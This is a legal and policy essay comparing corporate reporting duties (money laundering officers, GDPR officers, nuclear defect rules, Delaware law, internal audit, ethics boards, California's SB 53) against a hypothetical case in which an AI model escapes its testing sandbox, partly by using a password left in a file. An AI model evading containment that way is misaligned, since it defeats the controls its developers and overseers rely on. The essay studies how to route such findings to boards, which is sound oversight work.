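Under Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, an employee of a bank or other regulated business who suspects money laundering must tell the firm's nominated officer or go directly to the National Crime Agency. The nominated officer considers the report alongside the firm's other information. If the report gives her grounds for suspicion, she must inform the agency as soon as practicable. If she fails to do so, she commits a crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

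A nominated officer can commit this crime without suspecting anything, if the report gave her reasonable grounds to suspect. She might go to prison for honestly but foolishly dismissing a warning, which would not breach a Delaware officer's oversight duty. Her report can also stop the transaction, because she may not approve it until the agency consents or seven working days pass without a refusal. A refusal extends the wait by 31 days. A similar rule for AI would make the hypothetical developer hold its release while someone outside the company considered the engineer's finding.

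### Data protection officers and designated persons ashore

Article 37 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, including public bodies and companies whose core activities involve large-scale, systematic monitoring of people or large-scale handling of sensitive data, such as health records. The duty depends on what a company does with data, so a Californian company with European users may have to appoint one. Article 39 requires the officer to advise the company, monitor its compliance and deal with the regulator.

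Article 38 of the GDPR gives the data protection officer better job protection than any of the other people described here. The company must involve her in good time in every issue about personal data, give her the resources she needs and not instruct her on how to do her job. She reports directly to the highest level of management, and the company may not dismiss or penalise her for performing her tasks. National law can protect her further. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Germany may bar employers from dismissing these officers without just cause, so long as this doesn't undermine the GDPR's aims. But management can reject her advice, and the GDPR doesn't make her personally liable if the company then breaks the law.

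Shipping companies must appoint a similar person under the International Safety Management Code, which the main treaty on safety at sea makes binding. The code's background includes the 1987 capsizing of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that left port with its bow doors open. The accident killed 193 people. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, but managers on land had dismissed the request.

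The code requires companies to appoint a Designated Person Ashore, who must have direct access to the highest level of management. This person monitors safety and pollution prevention on each ship and ensures that ships get adequate resources and support from land. Crews must report accidents and hazardous situations to the company, which must have procedures for investigating and correcting them. The company must also audit itself at least once a year. The code does not protect the designated person from dismissal, and it sets no personal penalty. It penalizes the company, whose ships cannot trade internationally without a valid safety certificate.

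### Directors and nuclear defects

The US nuclear rule known as Part 21 puts duties on every director and "responsible officer" of the companies it covers, without creating a new post. A responsible officer is an executive with authority over the regulated work. The rule, titled *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* in the Code of Federal Regulations (June 2026 version), sets a deadline for each step.

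Suppose a company supplies a valve that differs from the specification in its purchase contract. The company must evaluate whether the difference could create a substantial safety hazard. It has 60 days from "discovery" to finish the evaluation or send an interim report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). If the evaluation finds a defect, the company must inform a director or responsible officer within five working days. That person must then notify the NRC within two days, and in writing within 30 days. She may ask somebody else to send the notice but remains responsible for it.

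A director or officer who knowingly and consciously fails to notify the NRC can face a civil penalty, and a wilful violation can be a crime. The company must keep its evaluations for at least five years and let the NRC inspect them. Operators of nuclear plants can meet the duty through other reporting rules, so Part 21 matters most for their suppliers.

The details may soon change. According to the NRC, an executive order of May 2025 gave it 18 months to finish revising all its regulations. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026) lists Part 21 among the parts affected by one proposal for small reactors.

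### The duties side by side

| Duty | Who is named | What they must look for | Reports go to | Protection from dismissal | Personal liability | Must the recipient act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 301 | The audit committee | Nothing; it receives accounting and auditing complaints | Audit committee | None in this section; section 806 protects staff who report fraud | None in this section | It needs a procedure for complaints, with no set response |
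| Sarbanes-Oxley section 307 | Lawyers who represent the company before the SEC | Nothing; they report evidence of which they become aware | Chief legal officer, then directors | May tell the board about a retaliatory firing | SEC penalties or suspension from SEC practice | Chief legal officer must inquire and, unless there is no violation, seek a suitable response |
| Auditor's duty | An outside accounting firm | Illegal acts that materially affect the accounts | Managers and audit committee, then the board | None in this provision | SEC penalty for wilfully failing to send it a required report | Board must notify the SEC within one business day |
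| US anti-money-laundering officer | One or more individuals | Failures in day-to-day compliance | Largely for the bank to decide; the bank reports to FinCEN | General whistleblower law | Civil penalties | No set response |
| UK nominated officer | One individual | Grounds for suspicion in reports from staff | National Crime Agency | General whistleblower law | Up to five years in prison | No duty to investigate, but the transaction may have to wait |
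| Data protection officer | One individual | Breaches of data protection law | Highest level of management | Company may not dismiss her for doing her job | None under the GDPR | No; management may reject her advice |
| Designated Person Ashore | One or more individuals | Safety and pollution problems on each ship | Highest level of management | None in the code | None in the code | Company must have procedures for correcting problems |
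| Nuclear Part 21 | Every director and responsible officer | The company must evaluate departures from specifications | NRC | None in Part 21; a separate federal law protects workers | Civil penalty if knowing; criminal if wilful | No set response from the NRC |

### Who has to go looking

The duties under section 301, section 307 and the British nominated-officer model are duties to pass on information that already exists. In the version of the invented case where nobody ran the sandbox test, there would be no complaint to receive under section 301 and no evidence for a lawyer to report under section 307. A nominated officer would be waiting for a member of staff to come to her.

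Someone modelled on the data protection officer or the Designated Person Ashore would be more likely to notice the gap, because monitoring is part of the job. So would a bank-style compliance officer, especially if an independent audit tested her work. But none of the laws that create these roles lists the experiments an officer must run or request, so she could monitor an AI developer in good faith for a year without thinking to ask whether its models leave their sandboxes. A lawmaker who wanted that test would have to require it explicitly or give someone the power to order it.

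Part 21 falls between the two groups. Once somebody identifies a departure from a specification, the company must find out how dangerous it is. This would help with the manager who reduced the engineer's finding to "sandbox misconfiguration", because the company would have to properly evaluate what the model did. But the duty depends on having a specification. A valve has one in its purchase contract, while an AI developer would need written requirements for its model, such as the release plan's assumption that the model stays in the environment its operators give it.

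The definition of "discovery" is also weak, because discovery happens only when someone completes the document that first identifies the problem. The 60 days don't start while the problem exists only in conversation. The lawyers in the invented case asked the engineer to stop writing emails, which could delay the start. The deadlines are also too long for a software release. If everyone used all the time allowed, the NRC would hear about a defect roughly ten weeks after discovery, but the engineer found hers nine days before launch.

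The narrowest duties generally carry the harshest personal penalties. A nominated officer can go to prison for ignoring a report, while a data protection officer, who must monitor the whole company, faces no penalty under the GDPR for missing something. That seems sensible, because it is much easier to prove that someone ignored a report than that they should have thought to run a particular test. A criminal penalty for failing to find a dangerous capability would probably make the job hard to fill, and whoever took it might report every anomaly to be safe. Haider's case shows that American regulators will sometimes penalise the person who runs a bad system, though the penalty there was a civil fine, which is much less severe than prison.

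The table also shows that the recipient of a report rarely has to fix the problem. The auditor's rule requires the board to tell the SEC, and the shipping code requires the company to have a corrective procedure, but neither guarantees that directors will hold back a dangerous product. The British rule comes closest to forcing a halt, because it can freeze a transaction before anyone has proved wrongdoing.

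### Which lawmaker could do this to an AI company?

Each of these duties to appoint someone is a condition of something the company wants to do: list its shares, run a bank, sail a ship, supply a reactor or process Europeans' data. American law doesn't generally require a licence to train an AI model, so a lawmaker would have to attach the duty to something else, and that choice largely determines who has the power to impose it.

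#### The internal affairs doctrine

American courts normally apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated to relations among its shareholders, directors and officers. This rule, called the internal affairs doctrine, exists because a director subject to several states' rules might be unable to obey one without breaking another. Sale's *Public Governance* quotes the Supreme Court's 1975 statement of the doctrine, which makes an exception where federal law expressly gives directors certain responsibilities towards stockholders.

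In 2005 the Delaware Supreme Court relied on the doctrine when it refused to apply a California statute to a Delaware company. The statute gave some shareholders a separate vote on mergers, even in companies incorporated elsewhere, if those companies did most of their business in California. A Delaware court would probably also refuse to apply a California law that changed what directors of Delaware companies owe their shareholders on AI safety.

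#### Delaware, and the way out of it

The state where a company is incorporated has the clearest authority to require such an appointment. Delaware's legislature could amend its corporation statute to require every frontier AI developer incorporated there to appoint a safety officer who reports to the board. It could also define the directors' duty to respond and let shareholders sue if they breach it. Without such a statute, a Delaware court would probably let the directors decide whether to appoint a safety officer, though the parties to a lawsuit can agree to create the post in a settlement.

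Such a statute would fit awkwardly with the rest of Delaware law, which Sale describes as a set of default rules that companies can mostly adapt. More than half of listed US companies were incorporated in Delaware when she wrote in 2013. Incorporation fees and taxes pay for a good part of the state's budget, so its legislators would have an obvious reason to avoid laws that companies dislike.

Companies incorporated in Delaware can leave by converting into corporations of another state, with the approval of the board and a majority of the voting shares. In February 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court made such moves easier to defend in court. It held that directors of the travel company TripAdvisor could ordinarily choose to move to Nevada as a matter of business judgment, even though officers and directors might face less liability there. Delaware adopted its new limits on shareholders' access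 to records that spring, after several prominent companies had left or talked of leaving.

At least one frontier developer has already left Delaware. SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok models, reincorporated in Texas in 2024. A 2025 Texas law lets a listed company require shareholders to hold up to 3% of its shares before they bring a derivative suit. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) put SpaceX's value at about $1.77 trillion at its offer price, so a 3% stake would be worth about $53 billion. Very few investors could meet that threshold.

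The risk that companies would leave Delaware is easy to exaggerate. Reincorporating elsewhere costs money and attracts attention, and investors may prefer the courts they know. Appointing one more officer is cheap for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. Directors would have a stronger reason to leave if the statute also exposed them to lawsuits for ignoring the officer. A Delaware-only rule is therefore least likely to drive companies away if it is mild, but a mild rule is also less likely to change what a board does.

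#### Other states

California cannot easily change the duties of directors of Delaware companies, but it can regulate employers and products within its borders. Its workplace safety rules already require every employer, including a Delaware company with an office in San Francisco, to identify someone with authority and responsibility for an injury prevention programme. The programme must include scheduled inspections to find hazards and a way for workers to report them without fear of reprisal.

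Another Californian law, a criminal statute from 1990, resembles Part 21. It requires a manager who actually knows of a serious concealed danger in a product or business practice to warn affected employees and notify the state's workplace safety agency within 15 days, or immediately if death or grave injury is imminent. Under the statute, managers can include someone with significant responsibility for testing a product. But they have no duty to search for dangers. The statute also covers only dangers already subject to an agency's regulatory authority, which would be hard to show for many AI risks.

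These rules govern the company's conduct towards workers and the public, so it couldn't avoid them by reincorporating in Texas. SB 53 takes the same approach, regulating developers according to the models they train. A state could probably require a frontier developer to appoint a safety officer, give her access to test results and let her report to a state agency. Its legal authority would be weaker if it told the board how to vote on her report, or let shareholders sue directors who ignored it.

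It is unclear how far a state may go in shaping the boards of companies incorporated elsewhere. In 2018 California required listed companies headquartered in the state to have women on their boards, wherever they were incorporated. A state court struck down the law in 2022 for violating California's guarantee of equal protection, but didn't settle how far states may go. A lawmaker who wanted to avoid the question could require the company to deliver the officer's report to its directors and punish the company if it didn't, without changing the directors' duties to shareholders.

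#### Congress and the listed developers

Congress can override all of this. Sale explains that federal law mostly regulated what companies disclose and left their internal structure to the states, until Sarbanes-Oxley moved some basic governance decisions to the federal level. She cites the legal scholar Mark Roe's point that the federal government could take away any or all of Delaware's authority over corporations. A federal duty would still apply to a developer that reincorporated from Delaware to Nevada or Texas. If Congress imposed the duty on companies that train powerful models or sell them in the United States, it would also cover companies that never list their shares.

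In her account, Congress tends to step in after a scandal, when the public has lost patience with companies regulating themselves. Sarbanes-Oxley fits this pattern. If AI follows it, Congress would create the federal post only after the disaster it was meant to prevent, and would probably design it around that disaster. Sarbanes-Oxley's complaint procedures deal with accounting because Enron and WorldCom were accounting scandals.

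The federal rules already cover several AI developers. Alphabet (Google DeepMind's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are publicly listed. SpaceX, a "rocket-and-AI company" (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*), went public in June 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal. OpenAI still appears to be privately held.

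Anthropic must therefore have an audit committee with a confidential channel for accounting complaints. Because a single group holds most of the votes, Anthropic is a controlled company, which Nasdaq exempts from some requirements for independent directors. The exemption doesn't cover the audit committee rules, although a newly listed company has up to a year to make every committee member independent.

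The duty on lawyers can apply before a company's shares start trading. The SEC applies it to any company that has filed a registration statement and not withdrawn it, even if the statement isn't yet effective. Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft. That probably did not count as a filing, but the company's later public filing did. The rule can also cover lawyers who work for a subsidiary on the parent's behalf, which could include some at Google DeepMind. It would cover OpenAI's securities lawyers once the company publicly filed to sell shares. Sarbanes-Oxley does not require anyone at these companies to look for a dangerous model.

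#### The company's own charter

A company can create a safety officer without waiting for a legislature to require one. Delaware law lets a company put almost any arrangement for running its business into its charter, provided it doesn't conflict with the law. An AI developer's charter could give the officer access to every test result and let her call a board meeting. It could even let her suspend a release until the directors vote, because Delaware permits a charter to take some decisions away from the board.

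A company that creates a safety officer post in its charter can usually remove it later. Under Delaware's ordinary rule, the board proposes a change to the charter and a majority of the voting shares must approve it. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its mission, holds another share that elects four of the seven directors. If the ordinary rule applies, either the founders or the directors elected by the Trust could block the post's removal or a move to another state. Public shareholders could not create the post on their own, or keep it if both groups wanted to remove it.

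## What reporting structures have been proposed for AI companies?

Most of the structures that researchers and developers have proposed for AI companies already exist at banks and listed companies, and a developer's board could adopt many of them by a simple vote. Their purpose is to give directors a source of information other than the executives they supervise. American lawyers worked on the same problem in the 1970s, after large companies admitted to illegal campaign contributions and payments to foreign officials. Some of their remedies were more drastic than those proposed for AI companies, and the criticisms of those remedies still apply.

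### Public directors and compulsory reports

In *Where the Law Ends* (1975), the law professor Christopher Stone argued that fines and lawsuits do too little to deter large companies. A company's structure spreads the cost of a penalty, makes it hard to trace an illegal act to one person, and gives employees reasons to keep embarrassing information from the board. DeMott's *Reweaving the Corporate Veil* (1977) adds that the *Graham* ruling may have encouraged this.

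Stone wanted the government to help choose directors. On DeMott's account, these "public directors" would fill a tenth of the seats at each large company. A federal agency would nominate them, and the other directors, rather than shareholders, would vote on whether to accept them. A public director would check that the company's internal systems handled critical information properly, and employees could bring concerns to him. The board could remove him only by a unanimous vote, or by a two-thirds vote if it could show cause. Stone also wanted a law requiring managers to bring certain categories of information to the board.

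The consumer advocate Ralph Nader wanted each director to oversee one subject, such as consumer protection, with help from staff who worked only for the board. John Coffee's article "Beyond the Shut-Eyed Sentry" (1977) used organisation theory to explain why bad news gets held up before it reaches the top of a company.

If the test engineer's company had a board of eleven, it would probably have one public director. She could send him her memo about the sandbox escape and he could show it to the other directors, but he would have only one vote on the release. A compulsory list would help her more if it included a model leaving its test environment, because her manager could no longer withhold the finding as too minor. DeMott objects that such lists will lag behind current problems, and that directors who know little about their company can't tell whether managers are obeying the law. An agency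 could update the list faster than a legislature, which partly answers DeMott's first objection, but somebody would still have to check what managers left out.

DeMott is harsher about public directors, and expects managers to meet them with hostility and evasion. Congress put government directors on the board of the Union Pacific Railroad in the nineteenth century, and Stone himself says they performed dismally. They complained that the other directors treated them as "spies and antagonists". Stone attributed the failure to their vague duties and lack of professional standing, and argued that business attitudes had since changed. DeMott points to similar failures at other companies and concludes that the fault lies with government-appointed directors as such.

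Her main example is Lockheed, an aircraft maker whose bank loans the US government guaranteed in 1971. Congress created a board to administer the guarantees, made up of the treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the SEC, and gave it some responsibility for the quality of Lockheed's management. In 1975 Lockheed revealed that it had paid large commissions to foreign agents, and that some of that money may have reached foreign officials. The news took the government board completely by surprise. This is only partial evidence against Stone, because the government board's members were not Lockheed directors and were not specifically assigned to check how information moved inside the company.

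Some companies have accepted compulsory reporting to settle lawsuits. The SEC accused Canadian Javelin of issuing overoptimistic press releases, and the settlement required the company to submit its releases to a committee of directors. One release then went through seventeen drafts. Such a rule is harder to apply to safety problems in AI companies. A company knows when it is about to issue a press release, but an engineer's manager has to recognise that a line in a log is serious before he can report it.

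### Internal audit

Schuett's proposal for internal audit follows the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use. The first line is the people who build and ship the product, and they are responsible for managing its risks. The second line is specialists, such as a risk team, who advise the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal auditors, who take no part in the work and tell the board whether the controls work. If the company has a chief risk officer, she tells the board how serious a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to rely on her assessment. Based on public information, Schuett thought no frontier developer had either post.

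An internal auditor at the engineer's company would examine how the company decides which tests to run, and ask through industry bodies what other developers test for. She would probably not run the sandbox test herself, but she might learn from this work that nobody was checking whether models leave their sandboxes.

She could also sit in on discussions of test results, interview staff and read their documents. If she compared a sample of logs with the weekly summaries, she might notice that the line about a misconfiguration left out what the model did. The audit committee would then learn about the escape and that it couldn't rely on this manager's summaries. Or the engineer could take her memo straight to internal audit, which Schuett points out would keep sensitive information inside the company.

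#### What to audit, and how often

Most audits would be too slow for a problem found nine days before release. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Frontier developers release major models about every 110 days, so three releases could go by between annual audits. Quarterly audits are rare even in high-risk industries, because each one can take weeks and occupies both staff and auditors. Even a rapid review of an unexpected problem takes six to eight weeks.

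Continuous auditing, in which software checks activity as it happens, could be fast enough. It might alert the auditors whenever a model in testing connected to an outside server. But it is expensive to set up, and someone has to think of each check in advance.

The company must also decide what its auditors examine. They can test the model's capabilities and safeguards, which gives the most direct evidence of danger but requires scarce specialists and produces results that go out of date quickly. They can check the systems around the model, such as access controls, logging and incident response. Or they can look at governance, meaning who makes decisions and how they learn of problems. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest and the slowest to go out of date, because auditors mostly need interviews and documents.

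A developer that bought only the cheap kind of audit might get reports that protect the company without informing its board. In 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, but it left known security flaws unpatched and attackers exploited them. At the AI developer, a governance auditor could find an escalation policy and a safety committee and conclude that all was well. Gomez and colleagues propose combining all three kinds of audit, so that one can catch a failure another misses. For the sandbox finding, an auditor would need to trace at least a few results from the original log to the directors' papers.

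#### Who does the auditing

Few people know both internal audit and frontier AI. Schuett suggests training people from each field in the other. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. A company can also hire an outside firm to do all the internal audit work, which is quick and looks more independent. The British bank Monzo started that way in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024. But a frontier developer would have to give the firm some of its most sensitive information, and the firm might also be trying to sell it consulting.

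Outside reviewers can also miss problems when a company keeps secrets from them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed a report by Anthropic on sabotage risks. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on responses to detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect the underlying sensitive evidence. A specialist working this way at the engineer's company might ask whether a model had ever left its sandbox, and someone who had read only the manager's summary could honestly say no. Someone on the audit team therefore has to be able to open the log. The company can limit the risk of leaks by giving auditors different levels of access, or by having them read the most sensitive files in a secure environment.

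Senior managers may also gain influence over the auditors. Schuett concedes that they often find informal ways to influence people who are formally independent, and he would add outside auditors and testers as a check. An auditor who recently worked on the safety team may have to judge controls she helped design, so Gomez and colleagues recommend a waiting period. Neither remedy helps much if the chief executive can end the auditor's career, so the board should control her appointment, pay and dismissal.

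Companies may care more about delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods, which could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that this delay would have been good for society and possibly for OpenAI, because rushed launches can be expensive. He cites Alphabet, which lost $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is weak, because internal auditors checking risk controls might well have missed a chatbot's mistakes. A stronger answer is that auditors can do much of their work between releases instead of starting shortly before a launch.

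### Ethics boards

An AI ethics board is a group, separate from the directors, that a company sets up to promote ethical behaviour. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests that whistleblowers could turn to it. An engineer could send it a memo about her concerns, and its members could take the memo to the directors' risk committee. They could also advise her to find a lawyer, or even to go to the press or a government agency. The ethics board could be a separate organisation under contract to the company, which would put more distance between its members and the managers she is worried about.

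The ethics board wouldn't discover the escape unless the company also gave it a role in testing or reviewing models. It usually can't force the directors to act. Staff have to know about the board and trust it, and at least one member needs experience with whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues find the idea very promising but warn that it "could easily make things worse".

Earlier ethics boards have a poor record. Google closed one a week after announcing it, following protests about some of its members. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for three years. In 2022 the company announced plans for drones with Tasers in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. The resignations alerted the public, but they showed that a company can easily ignore such a board.

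Ethics boards may also duplicate the work of internal audit, often using part-time members who lack the expertise to do it well. Schuett and colleagues reply that an extra check is worth having, particularly at a company with no internal auditors. They also admit that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the ethics board to do it. In his article on internal audit, Schuett worries that directors will tire of overlapping reports, and recommends that the groups doing the checks share terms and findings and write joint reports where they can. An engineer with nine days to spare would probably also prefer one obvious place to send her memo over three.

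### Committees of directors

Leo Strine, who wrote the *Marchand* opinion as chief justice of Delaware, argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) that companies should stop giving all their compliance work to the audit committee, which is already busy with the accounts. He would have each board create a committee for the company's particular industry, with first responsibility for legal compliance and for protecting the people whom the company's main business affects. At a frontier developer this would be a safety committee, and its members could be experts on AI instead of accounting.

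Strine also thinks companies have pursued independent directors at the expense of directors who know the industry. On 65% of S&P 500 boards in 2023, the chief executive was the only director who didn't count as independent. Directors who don't understand something may be embarrassed to say so. Enron, for example, set up entities that were supposed to protect it if its share price fell, but it funded them almost entirely with its own shares. Any director who asked how the entities would protect Enron when the shares fell would have seen that they couldn't.

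He therefore wants directors to see how the company's AI works and to ask basic questions about it. If the safety committee read the manager's summary, a director who had watched such a test might ask what the model did while the sandbox was misconfigured. The committee would then probably learn about the memo.

However, the committee still depends on managers to tell it about a misconfiguration. The committee might also be hard to fill, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or have money in one. Strine accepts that public companies need a strong group of independent directors, but he objects to boards that have almost nobody else. An AI developer could follow his advice by putting one or two directors with recent technical experience on a committee that outsiders control.

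Strine would also turn the compensation committee, which normally sets executives' pay, into a workforce committee that covers everything affecting staff and gives them a way to be heard. The engineer could write to it without going through her manager. Its members might not understand her memo, and complaints about pay might crowd it out, but they would only need to see that it mattered and pass it to the safety committee. They could also reduce the pressure to soften bad news if they stopped tying executives' bonuses to launch dates. Strine warns that employees won't believe what executives say about ethics if pay depends on sales alone.

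### The responsible officer

Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* outlines a law that would make large developers write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan would have to name a corporate officer with primary responsibility for carrying it out, and describe how staff can raise concerns about it. Before releasing a model, the developer would have to confirm that it had put the plan into practice.

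This officer resembles a designated reporting officer, but the proposal does not explicitly require the officer to look for problems or tell the board about them. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* describes such plans as an evolving safety tool and asks lawmakers to be flexible, which may explain why the role is so loosely defined.

At the engineer's company, the confirmation before release would give the officer a good reason to ask about recent tests. If the company had said in its plan that it contained its models during testing, the sandbox escape might make the confirmation false. The proposal would ban intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance and let the attorney general seek civil penalties for material violations after the company had 30 days to fix them. But if the officer had seen only the manager's summary, she could let the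 confirmation go out in good faith. She would have a stronger incentive to ask for the log if she had to sign the confirmation herself and say what she had checked.

Anthropic (2026) published a more demanding proposal in June. It keeps the responsible officer and adds an annual certification to a government agency, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. Developers would also have to give staff and contractors an anonymous internal channel for serious safety concerns, and publish a report on their models' risks at least every six months. The report would have to cover the risks of any model used internally that is substantially more dangerous than the ones they sell, which would give outsiders some information about models that customers and outside researchers never see.

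An independent evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, get access to the most capable models, question the company, and then publish a review. The evaluator could discover that models sometimes leave their sandboxes even if nobody in the company had noticed. The directors might then learn about it from the published review, quite possibly after the release.

The engineer's finding probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident under the proposal, since nobody stole the model's weights and nobody was hurt. Deceiving the developer to get around its controls can count, but using a password left in a file isn't clearly deception. Even if the finding did count, the company would have 15 days to tell the agency, and the release is in nine days.

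OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal law the same month. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) goes through it line by line. The law would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed the safety rules. The audit would include their internal controls and governance. The law would also protect employees who report severe risks to company leadership or a regulator. OpenAI's list of minimum requirements doesn't include a named officer or a report to the board.

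An auditor reviewing internal controls could trace where the engineer's finding got lost, though perhaps not until almost a year later. Khan objects that the developer would choose and pay its own auditor, and that hardly any auditors are qualified. She suggests rotating auditors or having someone else select them. She also asks whether government staff could do the work, since there are only about five frontier developers. OpenAI wants a federal agency to certify people who carry out technical assessments, which could eventually increase the supply of qualified auditors.

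### How each design would handle the sandbox escape

| Design | Who would produce the finding | Who would receive it | Would the board have to act? | Does it need new law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public directors | Test engineer | A government-nominated director | No | Yes |
| Compulsory list of reports | Test engineer | The board, if the list covers sandbox escapes | No | Yes, to bind managers by statute |
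| Internal audit | Test engineer, or an auditor who notices a missing test or a bad summary | Audit committee | No | No |
| Ethics board | Test engineer | Ethics board, then directors | Usually not | No |
| Industry-specific committee | Test engineer, or staff answering a director's question | Committee of directors | No | No |
| Workforce committee | Test engineer | Committee of directors | No | No |
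| Responsible officer | Test engineer, or staff answering the officer's questions | The officer, if staff tell her | No | Only for penalties and compulsory certification |
| Independent evaluator | Test engineer or evaluator | The public | No, but some versions let an agency seek to block releases | Only to make it compulsory |
| Annual outside audit | Test engineer or auditor | Depends on the law or the contract | No | Only to make it compulsory |

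All of these designs rely heavily on the engineer. Internal audit and independent evaluation are the most likely to help if she never runs the test, because auditors and evaluators have reason to look for gaps. Committees and ethics boards are better suited to when she has a memo that her manager won't pass on. A company could reasonably want both, and they would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

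### What a company can do alone

A developer's board could create an internal audit function, a safety committee and a workforce committee this month. It could also name a responsible officer and give that officer the duties that Anthropic's 2025 proposal leaves out. Appointing public directors requires a statute, because a government agency has to nominate them.

A board can abolish a voluntary committee as easily as it created one, and Google dissolved its ethics board after about a week. Competition also weakens voluntary structures. Schuett thinks the first developer with an internal audit function would earn good publicity, but that may be worth little to a company whose auditors have delayed a release while its rivals launch theirs. He concludes that developers shouldn't "grade their own homework" and that regulation will eventually be necessary, possibly including a requirement to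 have an internal audit function. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commit to assigning responsibility for checking how well they manage the most serious risks.

A legislature that wanted a named person to report to the board could combine Stone's list with Anthropic's responsible officer. The law would list the findings that directors must see, including a model leaving its test environment, and give the officer two days to report one. It could forbid the company to release the model until the directors had recorded a decision. It would also have to protect the officer from dismissal for reporting, and give the officer or an internal auditor access to the original logs, because a manager could otherwise still leave the finding out of the summary the officer receives.

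## What do AI laws require inside the company?

No AI law in the United States or Europe combines all of those elements. California comes closest to ensuring that directors hear staff concerns, because large developers there must share certain disclosures with the board every quarter. European law is stronger on testing, and Illinois has passed a law requiring an annual outside audit. None of these laws appears to oblige directors to act on what they learn. The most demanding text for directors is a voluntary accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026.

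### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It imposes heavier duties on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

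#### A rulebook the company writes itself

A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the "internal governance practices" that make sure staff follow the framework, and how the company handles the risk that a model it uses internally gets around oversight.

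The statute lets the company decide most of what goes into its framework. It doesn't list any tests, and it doesn't require a safety officer or board approval for a release. If the engineer's company says in its framework that it checks whether every model stays in its sandbox, skipping the check breaks the law. But if the framework says only that the company runs suitable evaluations, the company probably doesn't have to run that check.

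A company could make strict commitments in its framework, such as promising that the board's safety committee will see every serious test result before a release. It could withdraw the promise later, as long as it publishes the changed framework and its reasons within 30 days. Because breaking a promise can lead to a penalty, the company's lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague.

#### Who can report, and about what

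SB 53's whistleblower rules protect a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The test engineer probably qualifies, because her job is to assess such risks. A programmer on another team who happened to see the same log might not, and the definition doesn't mention contractors.

The Act protects a covered employee who reports a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct it. The company may not punish her for reporting or use a contract or policy to stop her. This protection applies only if she has reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic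 risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The sandbox escape looks like the last of these, but it happened in one run out of fifty and caused no damage, so it may not show a risk that large.

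The engineer might do better to allege a violation of the Act. If the company states in its framework that it contains its models during testing, the escape may be evidence that it isn't following the framework. Her legal protection would then depend partly on how precisely the company wrote the framework.

Employees outside the definition can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of law, including violations of SB 53. It usually gives less protection to someone who reports a danger that doesn't violate any law.

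#### The anonymous channel

Large developers must also give covered employees "a reasonable internal process" for anonymously disclosing the same two kinds of problem. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that her information points to such a problem. The company must then update her monthly on its investigation and any action it has taken. The Act therefore implies that the company will investigate, but sets no deadline for finishing.

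If the company's lawyers had restricted the engineer's memo, she would at least learn something from a monthly update, though not necessarily whether the directors had seen the memo.

At least once a quarter, the company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. On a natural reading, the directors must receive what the employee disclosed, not just a manager's brief description of it as a "sandbox misconfiguration". This is the most useful provision in the Act for internal reporting, because it gives staff a way to reach the board that their managers have no right to block.

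The route is slow, however. If the reports go out every 91 days, there is only about a one-in-ten chance that one will fall in the nine days before a release. The company may send a disclosure to the board sooner, but it doesn't have to. The quarterly duty also covers only what staff submit through the anonymous process. If the engineer gives her memo to her manager instead, SB 53 doesn't require the company to show it to the directors.

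#### Whether directors must act

SB 53 places its duties on the company. It mentions directors only as people who receive disclosures or might be accused in them, and it does not require them to discuss a disclosure, delay a release or record a decision. A company could choose to require a board decision in its framework, and it would then have to comply with that requirement.

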